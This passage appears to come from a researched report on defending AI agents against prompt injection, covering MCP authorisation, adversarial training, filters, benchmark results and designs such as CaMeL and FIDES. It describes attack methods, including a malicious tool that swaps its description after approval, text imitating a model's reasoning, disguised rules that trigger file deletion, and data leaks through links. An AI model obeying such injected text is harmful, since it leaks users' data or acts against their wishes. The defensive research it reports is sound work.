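If the agent later needs more access, the server refuses the request and lists the missing scopes, and the client asks for a new token. This supports least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its present task needs, for only as long as it needs it. However, the client is supposed to request all its earlier scopes along with the new ones, so that it keeps permissions it may need again. An agent that works on many things in one session could therefore build up broad access through a series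 of reasonable requests, unless something ends the session or narrows the token.

The MCP specification makes authorisation optional. Servers that run on the user's own machine take their credentials from the environment instead of using the specification's authorisation process. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025), the version in force when the US National Security Agency (NSA) reviewed the protocol, also made authorisation optional.

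The NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026) warns that MCP has spread faster than its security has developed. Many implementations have no authentication, and those that have it often fail to distinguish permission to read a record from permission to change or delete it. The agency also criticises the protocol for neither requiring tokens to expire nor setting rules for revoking them. In one of its examples, users of a GitHub tool had to give it access to all their repositories, public and private. That single approval created Willison's lethal trifecta, since a compromised tool could then copy private code into a public repository.

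The July revision came after the NSA's guidance and addresses part of it. It explains how clients can obtain refresh tokens, which let an agent on a long task replace an expired access token without asking the user again. It also adds a defence against mix-up attacks, in which a malicious authorisation server tricks a client into handing over a code that another server issued. The client now records the expected server and compares it with the name in the reply. The Agentic AI Foundation, which governs MCP, says this closes off the whole class of attack. That currently overstates the protection, because the specification only recommends that servers include their name, and a client may accept a reply without one if the server has not advertised the feature.

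### Approved tools, gateways and tools that change

MCP's authorisation rules control access to a server but don't establish whether the organisation should use it. OpenAI therefore recommends a registry of approved tools that records who owns each tool, what it is expected to do, and which agents may use it. Approval should cover specific actions, because searching support tickets carries a very different risk from deleting them, even when one connector offers both. Reviewers should also check each tool in combination with the agent's other tools.

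The Model Context Protocol (MCP) blog (2026) describes the project's registry, launched in preview in 2025, as an open catalogue for finding public servers. The NSA suggests that organisations use the same kind of service internally to list servers they have reviewed. It warns that maintainers have abandoned many popular servers, and advises organisations to apply their strictest code review to MCP projects and run servers locally where they can. Tools for public data should be separate from tools that handle health or financial records.

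A registry has no effect if agents can connect to tools outside it. A gateway, which is a checkpoint between agents and tools, can enforce the registry. In the OpenID Foundation's version, the gateway confirms the agent's identity, verifies the tool, and issues a short-lived token for a single operation. The agent never holds a standing permission, and the gateway can log every call.

Gateways for MCP are still immature. The NSA describes MCP-aware proxies as limited and advises caution in using them with sensitive data. The OpenID Foundation found that some inspection tools can no longer inspect the traffic when a connection switches from ordinary web requests to a continuous stream. Employees may also set up MCP servers that bypass the gateway. The NSA tells organisations to scan their networks regularly for such servers, because a server can move to a different port between scans. It also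 recommends an ordinary filtering proxy on outgoing connections, a much older and better-tested technology.

A tool can become dangerous after it has been approved. The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected a malicious MCP server to an agent that also had access to a user's WhatsApp messages. The server presented a harmless description at installation and replaced it with a malicious one after its second use. The new description led the agent to expose the messages without any notice to the user. Reviewing the server at installation would not have revealed this. The NSA reports that a trusted server can often gain new capabilities without approval.

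OpenAI advises organisations to treat a meaningful change in a tool's actions as a security event. If a connector that could only read gains the ability to write, the new function should stay blocked until its owner reviews it. This works only if the change appears in the tool's published description, because a gateway can't inspect a remote server's code. Local tools avoid that problem, but the organisation then has to install security fixes itself.

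### Which parts have shipped

The largest recent change for companies is an MCP extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization. Normally each employee approves each server separately, and InfoQ (2026) reports that this scales poorly in large organisations. The extension lets a company control who may connect to which server through its identity provider, the system employees already use to sign in. Employees sign in once, and their approved tools are connected automatically. *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026) announced in June that the extension was stable and that Anthropic, Microsoft and Okta, a large identity provider, were adopting it.

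Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* describes its product as the first implementation. An administrator authorises a connector once, and employees inherit access through their existing groups. Okta was the only identity provider supported at launch, according to WorkOS, which sells sign-in software. Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, had the feature in preview. Ramp, a finance software company, said in a customer quotation published by WorkOS that it had connected 2,000 employees this way.

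The extension makes access easier to grant and withdraw centrally, but it is poorly suited to the invoice problem because access depends on the employee's role rather than the agent's task. The identity provider also doesn't receive the traffic between the agent and the tool, as the MLOps Community's *MCP 2026–07–28* explains, so it can't block a particular action. Since employees no longer approve each connection, one careless decision by an administrator could expose a whole department.

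The extension uses a method for cross-application access that is still an IETF draft. An identity provider trusted by both applications issues a statement confirming the user's identity, and the agent's software exchanges it for an access token to the second application, so the user does not have to sign in again. MCP's core rules also rely on drafts, including OAuth 2.1, the revision of OAuth on which they are based. A feature can therefore be in commercial use before the standards it relies on are final.

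| Work | Status by autumn 2026 | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0, OpenID Connect and SPIFFE | Established and widely deployed | Delegated access, user sign-in and software identity |
| MCP authorisation | Published in the July 2026 specification, but optional | Tokens limited to one MCP server |
| Enterprise-Managed Authorization | Stable and opt-in; available in Claude and in preview in VS Code in June | Central control over who can connect to which server |
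| Cross-application access | IETF draft, already used in products | Access to a second application without another sign-in |
| Transaction tokens | Draft with little implementation as of March | Tokens limited to one transaction |
| Agent authentication and authorisation | IETF working-group draft | A framework that combines the standards above |

Between July and 9 September, an IETF working group adopted the framework by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced their version with its own. Adoption means that the group has agreed to work on the text, which may still change substantially and may never become a published standard. Some of the specifications the framework depends on are also unfinished. According to IETF meeting notes from July, the same group was preparing one of them for final review, while participants working on another were still discussing what kind of name a program's certificate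 should contain.

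## Can models and filters resist malicious instructions?

Credentials can't stop the invoice agent from following a hidden instruction to pay a false bill. Developers therefore also train the model to resist such instructions, or filter what it reads and does. Most of these defences are probabilistic, so it matters how often they fail. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in a given test that achieve the attacker's goal.

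### Training a model to rank and resist instructions

OpenAI trains its models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks each piece of text by its source. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) lists the sources from highest to lowest as system messages, developer messages, user messages and tool responses. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the higher-ranked source. In the email example, the stranger's message reaches the model as a tool response, so the user's request for a summary outranks anything in it.

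The model learns this ranking from examples. In one training task, a high-ranked message forbids the model from ever revealing a PIN, a lower-ranked message is designed to extract it, and a simple program checks whether the attempt worked. But the ranking only helps if the model detects a conflict, and an attacker can avoid an obvious conflict by presenting the malicious step as something the user's task requires.

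In adversarial training, developers attack the model during training and reward it for resisting. They collect the attacks from red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it), other models and real incidents. These collections are small, so a model can learn to recognise the attacks in them and remain vulnerable to new ones.

OpenAI uses GPT-Red, a model trained to attack other models while they train to resist it. Each round starts with an ordinary task, such as reading email. The training software pauses the task at a point where the agent takes in outside content. GPT-Red receives a goal, such as leaking simulated private data, and may edit one tool response or a few files. It tests drafts on the defending model before submitting a final attack. Automated checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, for example by changing something a real attacker could not reach. The defender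 then resumes its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works. The defender earns one only if it resists the attack and finishes the original task, so that it can't score well by ignoring all its email.

Early in training, the attack model GPT-Red told the model it was attacking to ignore its previous instructions. As the defending models improved, it used more elaborate attacks, including text that imitates the defending model's own reasoning. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), this imitation fooled GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time but works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI trained on GPT-Red's attacks. OpenAI also found no increase in refusals of legitimate requests.

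Wallace and colleagues tested whether this resistance extends to unfamiliar attacks. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also excluded some kinds of task, including all agentic coding, from the training. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests. That is a large improvement against attacks chosen to be hard, but Wallace and colleagues call robustness "far from solved".

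### Marking text, filtering it and checking links

Developers can also change the prompt without retraining the model. One method, called spotlighting, adds markers that help the model distinguish the text it should obey from the text it should only read. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) describes a version that marks the trusted text and tells the model to pay extra attention to it. Developers can also mark tool outputs as untrusted. A related method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model doesn't lose track of it. Both methods are easy to add, but they rely on the model to follow the markers or the reminder.

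Classifiers can screen text on its way into or out of the main model. If one flags something, the harness can withhold the text or block the response. Developers typically build a classifier by fine-tuning a small language model on a mixture of harmless prompts and known attacks. They can add it to an existing agent without changing the main model. They also have to decide how strict to make it, because a stricter filter blocks more legitimate text.

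Anthropic's auto mode uses two checks. The first scans incoming content for hidden instructions, and the second reviews risky actions before the agent carries them out. The second can catch an attack that the first missed, because forwarding an inbox to a stranger looks suspicious even if the instruction to do it seemed harmless.

Some filters try to catch an injection by its effect on the agent. MELON, a research system, runs the agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by an instruction to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool calls both times, the user's request can't have caused them, so an instruction in the tools' output probably did.

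Link checks are meant to stop a hijacked agent from leaking data through web addresses. The agent can write a password into an address and open that address, which sends the password to whoever runs the site. A link check examines the address first. For example, it could compare the address with an index of pages already known to be public. An address made up to carry one user's data would not be in the index, so the software could block it or ask the user. This works without anyone recognising the injection, and comparing an address with a list is deterministic. But it protects only against leaks through links, so a hijacked agent that can send email or delete files can still do harm.

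### Adaptive attacks on twelve defences

Researchers often test a defence by running a fixed list of known attacks against it. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argued in October 2025 that this gives misleading results. They tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed or adjusted to target a specific defence. Ten dealt wholly or partly with prompt injection, and the other two with jailbreaks.

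All their attacks involve trying something, seeing how close it came to working, and using the result to improve the next try. In some tests, a model generated variations on an attack and kept the most successful. In others, the researchers used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to train a model to write better attacks. They also used a mathematical method that needs access to the target model's internals, and ran an online competition with more than 500 human participants.

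| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching | Mark or repeat the trusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks prepared in advance | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Classifiers | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how MELON works |

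On a fixed set of attacks, spotlighting and prompt sandwiching had let through as few as 1%, and MetaSecAlign 2%. One reason for the gap is that designers build defences with known attacks in mind, and sometimes train on them, so a good score may show only that the defence recognises familiar examples. A fixed attack also stays the same when it fails, whereas a human attacker would reword it. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public tests were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

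Familiar examples are a poor guide to what an attack will look like. One attack that got past a classifier was worded as a routine company rule about logging calendar changes, but following the rule required deleting a file. Nothing in it looked like an attack, and a filter strict enough to catch it would also block many real messages from colleagues.

The study deliberately favoured the attackers. Nasr and colleagues gave them ample computing power, and the automated attacks on classifiers used the classifier's confidence score. The researchers wanted to test whether attacks were possible, not how many resources they would require. Success rates can't be compared between defences because the tests differed.

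The study is also over a year old, and its findings on training apply mainly to models trained on attacks prepared in advance. Nasr and colleagues point out that in earlier work on image recognition, adversarial training gave meaningful protection only when it generated new attacks as the model learned. GPT-Red does this for language models, so their results do not show that OpenAI's newer approach fails.

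### A public competition against 13 models

*The Attacker Moves Second* tested add-on defences. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared the models themselves, using results from a three-week public competition run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for developers and governments. Its partners included OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK and US governments' AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, whose names the organisers hid, and succeeded 8,648 times.

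The competition used 41 scenarios involving office tools, coding and control of a computer screen. In one, a user asks an agent to check for urgent email. The attacker controls the text of a marketing message in the inbox and must make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. In nearly every scenario, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it.

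Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates exclude attacks in which the agent took the harmful action but revealed it in its reply. With those included, Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and the most resistant models did so in 1% to 3%. The excluded attacks matter because an organisation whose data has already leaked gains little from learning about it in the agent's reply.

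A model with a low attack success rate per attempt can still be vulnerable in many kinds of task. Participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios used in the main rounds, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all of them. Successes accumulated at a fairly steady pace for every model, so attackers did not run out of ideas during the competition.

Dziemian and colleagues then replayed 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model, worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had broken Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. One template, which presents the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, worked with minor changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

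Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which tool call to aim for. Real attackers usually know less. But the bound also depends on the participants' skill, and OpenAI has since found a stronger attacker, GPT-Red, which succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1 in a replica of the competition, far more than the human participants had managed. The competition's models are also old by now, and most ran with reasoning mode off, although Gemini 2.5 Pro had it on and still came last.

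### Results from late 2026

Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times and uses the attacks it collects to test newer models. In July 2026, Anthropic published results from one such test in the system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report issued with the model. The test used 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. According to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), the success rate against Opus 5 was 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% over 15 attempts.

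By December, Google's models had similar results. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* puts Gemini 4 Argon at 2.3% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 2.5% within 15 attacks, with Anthropic's models close behind.

| Test | Who ran it | Attempts or test cases | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's benchmark, July 2026 | Published by Anthropic, using Gray Swan's attacks | 15 attempts | Claude Opus 5: 2.0%; Claude Opus 4.8: 5.5%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 20.0% |
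| Browser test, July 2026 | Anthropic | 129 scenarios | Claude Opus 5: 3.7% alone, 0% with auto mode |
| Indirect injection test, October 2026 | OpenAI | One overall score | GPT-6 Sol: 2.87% |
| Gray Swan's public tracker, December 2026 | Gray Swan | 15 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon: 2.3%; Nemotron 3.5 Super VL: 94.3% |

OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injection attacks (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). For direct injection, where the attacker types to the model, OpenAI's figure was 99.99%. The indirect injection score is the one that matters for an agent that reads strangers' email.

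Nemotron 3.5 Super VL is an open-weight model from Nvidia that anyone can download and run. A company that does so has to supply its own safeguards, and the December results suggest that it would need them. The gap between the best and worst models is now much larger than any difference among the leading ones, so an organisation's choice of model affects its security.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the absence of successful attacks in Anthropic's browser test depends on auto mode. Without it, Claude Opus 5 had a higher attack success rate than the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, at 3.7% against 0.93%. If each of the 129 scenarios is treated as a single independent trial, zero successes is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%. The result also applies only to the attacks Anthropic tried, at a time when outside attackers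 had had little chance to study the defence.

Newer models aren't always harder to attack. According to thezvi's commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI noticed while preparing GPT-6.2 in November that the model's resistance to jailbreaks had got worse, and adjusted the model.

Gray Swan is more independent than a developer testing its own model, but developers also pay it to test models privately. Gray Swan (2026) states that it funds its public tests itself, keeps control of the findings and has published a conflict-of-interest policy. It keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. The company now uses a second version of its prompt-injection benchmark, so the July and December figures may come from different attacks, and the small differences between the leading models are not a reliable basis for ranking them.

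Models do much worse in tests by security vendors. *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Simon Segal, 2026) tested eight leading models as office agents in 147 scenarios, and every model failed in most of them. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* claims successful attacks on models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon. Both companies have a commercial interest in showing that models need outside protection, just as developers have one in showing that their models are safe. The vendors' and developers' results can still both be accurate, because attack success rates depend on how hard the scenarios are and which attacks are used. Developers also use different tests from one another. VentureBeat found that OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 with an internal evaluation of connectors, while Anthropic used Gray Swan's attacks and its own browser test.

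Competitions with live attackers avoid some of the problems of testing with a fixed set of attacks. In Gray Swan's November 2026 challenge, participants broke the most resistant of 24 models in 0.3% of attempts and the least resistant in 11.4%, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. These rates can't be compared directly with the earlier ones because the company's competitions collect jailbreaks as well as prompt injections. Still, people who can adjust their attacks can break even the best models.

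Most of these tests attack a model in a simulated task, without all the protections of a finished product. A newer competition offers prizes for attacks on the finished agents that companies ship. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes it as a three-week bug bounty that Reflection and other leading developers are sponsoring.

Attacks that unfold slowly are a bigger omission. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that persist across sessions, such as memory poisoning. A model may therefore score well on every test above without anyone having checked whether a note planted in its memory will mislead it in a later session.

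### From one attempt to a hundred

An attack's success rate means little without the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A defence that stops 99% of attempts therefore has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of failing at least once in 100 attempts.

The same formula shows that two seemingly conflicting figures could be consistent. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of attempts against GPT-5.6, while Anthropic's table gives a 20.0% rate of at least one success in 15 attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of about 1.5% per attempt would produce Anthropic's figure. The two tests used different attacks, so this does not prove that their results agree.

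Real attempts are not independent, and Claude Opus 4.5 resisted repeated attacks much better than the formula for independent attempts predicts. In a Gray Swan test reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have reached about 38% within ten and 99% within 100.

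The likely explanation is that some targets are much easier than others. If nine out of ten scenarios resist every attack and attacks on the tenth succeed 10% of the time, the average success rate is 1%. After 100 attempts on each scenario, the attacker will almost certainly have broken only the weak one. That is 10% of the scenarios, rather than the 63% expected if every attempt had a 1% chance of success. This is only partly reassuring, because the average greatly understates the risk to an organisation whose agent does the job in the weak scenario.

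Attempts may also not be independent, because an attacker can learn from each failure. Wallace and colleagues compared two attackers with the same number of tries, one that started from scratch each time and one that saw the model's response before trying again. The second succeeded more often, especially with many tries. An attacker can also reuse an attack that works. In the public competition, attacks that had succeeded once against the Claude and GPT models worked at least half the time when the researchers reran them.

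Attacks spread over a conversation show a similar effect. They matter for agents that talk to strangers, such as customer-support agents. Cisco, which makes networking and security products, tested 15 models with single messages and with longer conversations in which the attacker could rephrase and build up gradually. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that the success rate against GPT-5.4 rose from 2.7% with single messages to 24.7% in conversations, and against Claude Opus 4.6 from 3.6% to 16.2%. The rate fell for three Amazon models, including Nova Micro, where it dropped from 64.9% to 30.9%. A model's success rate in conversations therefore can't be estimated by multiplying its single-message rate by a fixed number.

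### Whether falling success rates are enough

Developers argue that training and filters make attacks take more effort by lowering their success rate. They do not claim that these defences will stop every attack, and describe them as one layer among several. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 12 attempts on average to succeed once at a success rate of 8.5%, and about 500 at 0.2%. Each attempt against a real organisation may mean planting a web page or sending an email and waiting for the agent to read it. Hundreds of failed attempts also give the organisation more chances to notice the attack.

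There is some direct evidence on cost, although it concerns jailbreaks. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a press release from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, finding a reusable jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which FAR.AI takes to mean a cost above $14,200. Someone looking for dangerous information can switch to a model that can be jailbroken cheaply, but someone attacking a company's agent has to break the model the company chose, so a resistant model gives more protection in that case.

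But attackers can practise on a simulation before they attack the victim. OpenAI demonstrated this with an AI-run vending machine in its office. It gave GPT-Red a description of the system and a simulation to practise on before letting it attack the real machine. GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals, which were to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order. An outsider who can rent the model a company uses and guess how the company has set it up could practise in the same way, without the company seeing any of the failed attempts.

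General-purpose models may also make attacks cheaper. OpenAI reserves GPT-Red for internal use, but in the replica of the competition, the general-purpose GPT-5.5 roughly matched human red-teamers at writing attacks without testing them first. If attackers can get such models to write attacks for them, skilled labour will make up less of an attack's cost. Developers will then be in a race with attackers in which better models improve both the attacks and the training against them.

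Layers of defence work best when they fail for different reasons. A filter that reads the same deceptive text as the main model may well make the same mistake. A rule enforced outside the model, such as a list of approved recipients, does not have that weakness. Nasr and colleagues got past several filters used together, though they still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

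## Can system design keep a malicious instruction from taking effect?

Some injections will get past both training and filters, so organisations can also try to design an agent whose model can't do anything serious even when it follows an attacker's instructions. Every such design makes the agent less useful in some way.

### The Rule of Two

Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a single session:

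- it processes input that an attacker could have written
- it can access sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate externally

Meta based the rule partly on Willison's lethal trifecta and offers it as an interim measure until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. Its third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changing things as well as sending data out, so the rule also covers damage without data theft.

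Meta gives examples of agents that comply. A research assistant can browse any site and fill in forms if it runs in a sandbox with no saved logins and little private data. A coding agent can change production systems if a filter lets in only material from trusted authors. A travel assistant that reads the web and knows the user's private details must ask the user before booking or paying for anything.

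The travel assistant can still make bookings, so it complies only because the user confirms each one. Meta lets an agent have all three properties if a person or some other reliable check supervises it, but acknowledges that a user may confirm an action without checking it.

The rule forbids an agent from doing all three unsupervised, which excludes much of what companies want agents for. A support agent could not read customers' emails, look up their accounts and issue refunds overnight. Meta concedes that the rule suits background work poorly, because asking a person would be disruptive or ineffective.

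An organisation can sometimes split such a job into stages. The agent might research a topic on the open web, then permanently lose the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. Malicious text from the web may still be in its context, but the agent can no longer send out what it reads.

### Separating planning from reading

Other designs separate the part of the agent that reads untrusted text from the part that chooses actions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns of this kind. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. The researchers, from organisations including IBM, Google and ETH Zurich, doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees with current models, so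 each pattern restricts what the agent can do.

| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results, but the agent can't respond to them either |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads untrusted data | Change the content of a call, such as the text of an email |
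| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text | Falsify the information that the second model extracts |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and other models | Change the data that the program handles |
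| Context minimisation | The harness removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Affect the action the model chooses before the removal |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate map-reduce with an agent that finds this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. In a simple design, an instruction in one malicious file could make the agent collect other files and send them to an attacker. With map-reduce, a separate model reads each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. The malicious file could still be wrongly sent to the accounts department, but it can't affect how any other file is handled.

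Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern in 2023. A planning model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never receives untrusted text. A reading model processes that text but has no tools. Ordinary software passes information between them under placeholder names. For example, the reading model might find an email address in a web page, which the software stores as "VAR". The planning model can then address a message to VAR without receiving the address itself, and the software fills it in when it calls the email tool.

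An injection can't add a step to the plan because the planning model never reads it. But it can make the reading model return a wrong answer, which the agent then uses in carrying out the plan. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a mathematical analysis of such designs, gives an example in which the reading model copies private notes into a reply and the agent sends it, leaking the notes even though every step was in the original plan.

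### One request through CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Google DeepMind researchers, presents CaMeL, a system that addresses this weakness by tracking where each piece of data came from. Willison acknowledges the flaw in his own pattern and explains CaMeL with the request "Send Bob the document he requested in our last meeting".

Suppose the user's meeting notes contain Bob's address and the title of the document. The planning model sees the request and a description of the available tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python programming language, which might look like this:

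```
notes    = find_notes("last meeting with Bob")
address  = ask_reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
title    = ask_reader("Which document did Bob request?", notes)
document = get_file(title)
send_email(address, document)
```

Software called an interpreter runs the program line by line. `ask_reader` calls the reading model, which has no tools and can only return an answer. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that the interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. The labels on the address and the title show that both came from the notes.

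Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy, a small function written in ordinary code. The policy allows or denies the call based on the tool, the values the program would pass to it and those values' labels. For `send_email`, the policy might require the recipient to be one of the document's permitted readers.

Instructions hidden in the notes by an attacker could make the reading model return the attacker's address and the title of the payroll file. The program would then fetch the file and try to send it, but the policy would deny the call because the attacker is not one of the file's permitted readers, even if no model recognised the attack.

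The attacker could instead change only the title, naming another document that Bob is allowed to read. The policy would then allow the call, and Bob would receive the wrong document. CaMeL limits where data can go, but doesn't guarantee that the agent does what the user wanted.

### The cost in completed tasks

The usual test for these designs is AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, messaging, banking and travel software, with injections planted in what the agent reads. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares the published results. With OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Attacks of the kind CaMeL is designed to stop never succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens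 as the undefended agent.

Tests with newer models found a larger drop in task success in a harder setting. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on professional tasks in which one agent delegates work to several others. Running each agent under CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across all five models and 13.4 points across the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The planning model has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any of it, so the researchers had to add a description of each tool's output format to get reasonable results.

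Peters-Gill and colleagues also ran 949 attack cases against each model in a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against the older GPT-4.1 but never against GPT-5.5. On this test, an organisation using GPT-5.5 would take on CaMeL's drawbacks and see no benefit. The researchers warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is safe, because the set of attacks was fixed. CaMeL could still be useful to such an organisation because its protection doesn't depend on how well the model resists new attacks.

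### Labels on everything the agent has read

CaMeL requires a complete plan at the start, whereas FIDES lets the model choose each step as it works. Zanella-Béguelin and other Microsoft researchers introduced FIDES in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. Information-flow control labels data and uses the labels to restrict where the data can go. FIDES uses one label for whether the data is trustworthy and another for who may see it. Software outside the model combines the labels of everything the model has read so far, keeping the most restrictive of each, and checks the combined labels before each tool call.

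Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example without an attacker. Alex asks an agent to answer his unanswered email. One message, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but isn't allowed to see them yet. Only Alex and Priya may read the first message, and only Alex and Marco the second. Once the agent has read both, anything it writes may go only to people who could read both:

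{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The agent therefore can't send Marco a reply without asking Alex first, even if the reply doesn't mention sales. If Priya had copied Marco into her message, the agent could have replied on its own.

The rule is cautious because the software can't tell which parts of its context the model used. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) acknowledges that after an agent reads one untrusted message, the rest of its run counts as untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes the message. Developers can reduce this problem by combining FIDES with Willison's pattern, so the main model sees only a placeholder and a second model without tools reads the untrusted text.

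Progent, a research system for programmable tool policies, uses simpler checks. Its rules specify which tools an agent may call and with what values. For example, a rule could allow payments only to accounts on a list. Progent doesn't track where an account number came from, so it can't detect when an attacker replaces the user's chosen account with another on the list. According to Narisetty and colleagues, Progent's developers reported that it cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%.

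| | CaMeL | FIDES | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the model chooses its steps | Before reading any untrusted data | As it works | As it works |
| What the software checks | The origin and permitted readers of each value | The combined labels of what the model has read | The tool's name and the values passed to it |
| What a developer has to do | Rebuild the agent and write policies | Label data sources and set limits for tools | Put a proxy in front of the tools and supply rules |

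### What the guarantee covers

Peters-Gill and colleagues define CaMeL's central guarantee as control-flow integrity. The agent can take only the steps its plan allows, and the plan comes only from the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data can still determine which branch of the plan the agent follows. If the plan is to accept a meeting when the calendar is free and decline it otherwise, a false calendar entry can make the agent decline.

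The guarantee also doesn't prevent data from leaking unless someone has written suitable policies. In the request about Bob's document, CaMeL would have sent the payroll file to the attacker if it had no policy on email. CaMeL also checks policies one call at a time, which makes some requirements hard to express. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that wants its agent to resolve or escalate every incident before finishing. Their extension, CaMeLoT, analyses the whole plan before anything runs and looks for a sequence of steps that would break the requirement. If it finds one, it describes the sequence to the planning model, which can try to repair the plan. CaMeLoT may reject safe plans because it simplifies how loops behave.

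The labels also have to be correct. Most designs trust whatever the user types, so if a user pastes in text from a malicious website, the system gives that text the same authority as the user's own request. Microsoft's version of FIDES treats a tool as trusted and public if the developer forgets to label it.

Even correct labels can miss a leak. Suppose a plan is to send a colleague a harmless message only if some private notes mention a merger. The message contains no private data, but the colleague can learn whether the notes mention a merger from whether the message arrives. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows that labels fail to protect some plans if they track data but not which branch the plan takes. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two leaks of this general kind in their own system, including one that works by triggering an error.

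These controls apply to actions, so they do little about misleading content. A poisoned report can still lead an agent to write a false summary, and the user may act on it. The CaMeL paper explicitly excludes this harm from the system's scope.

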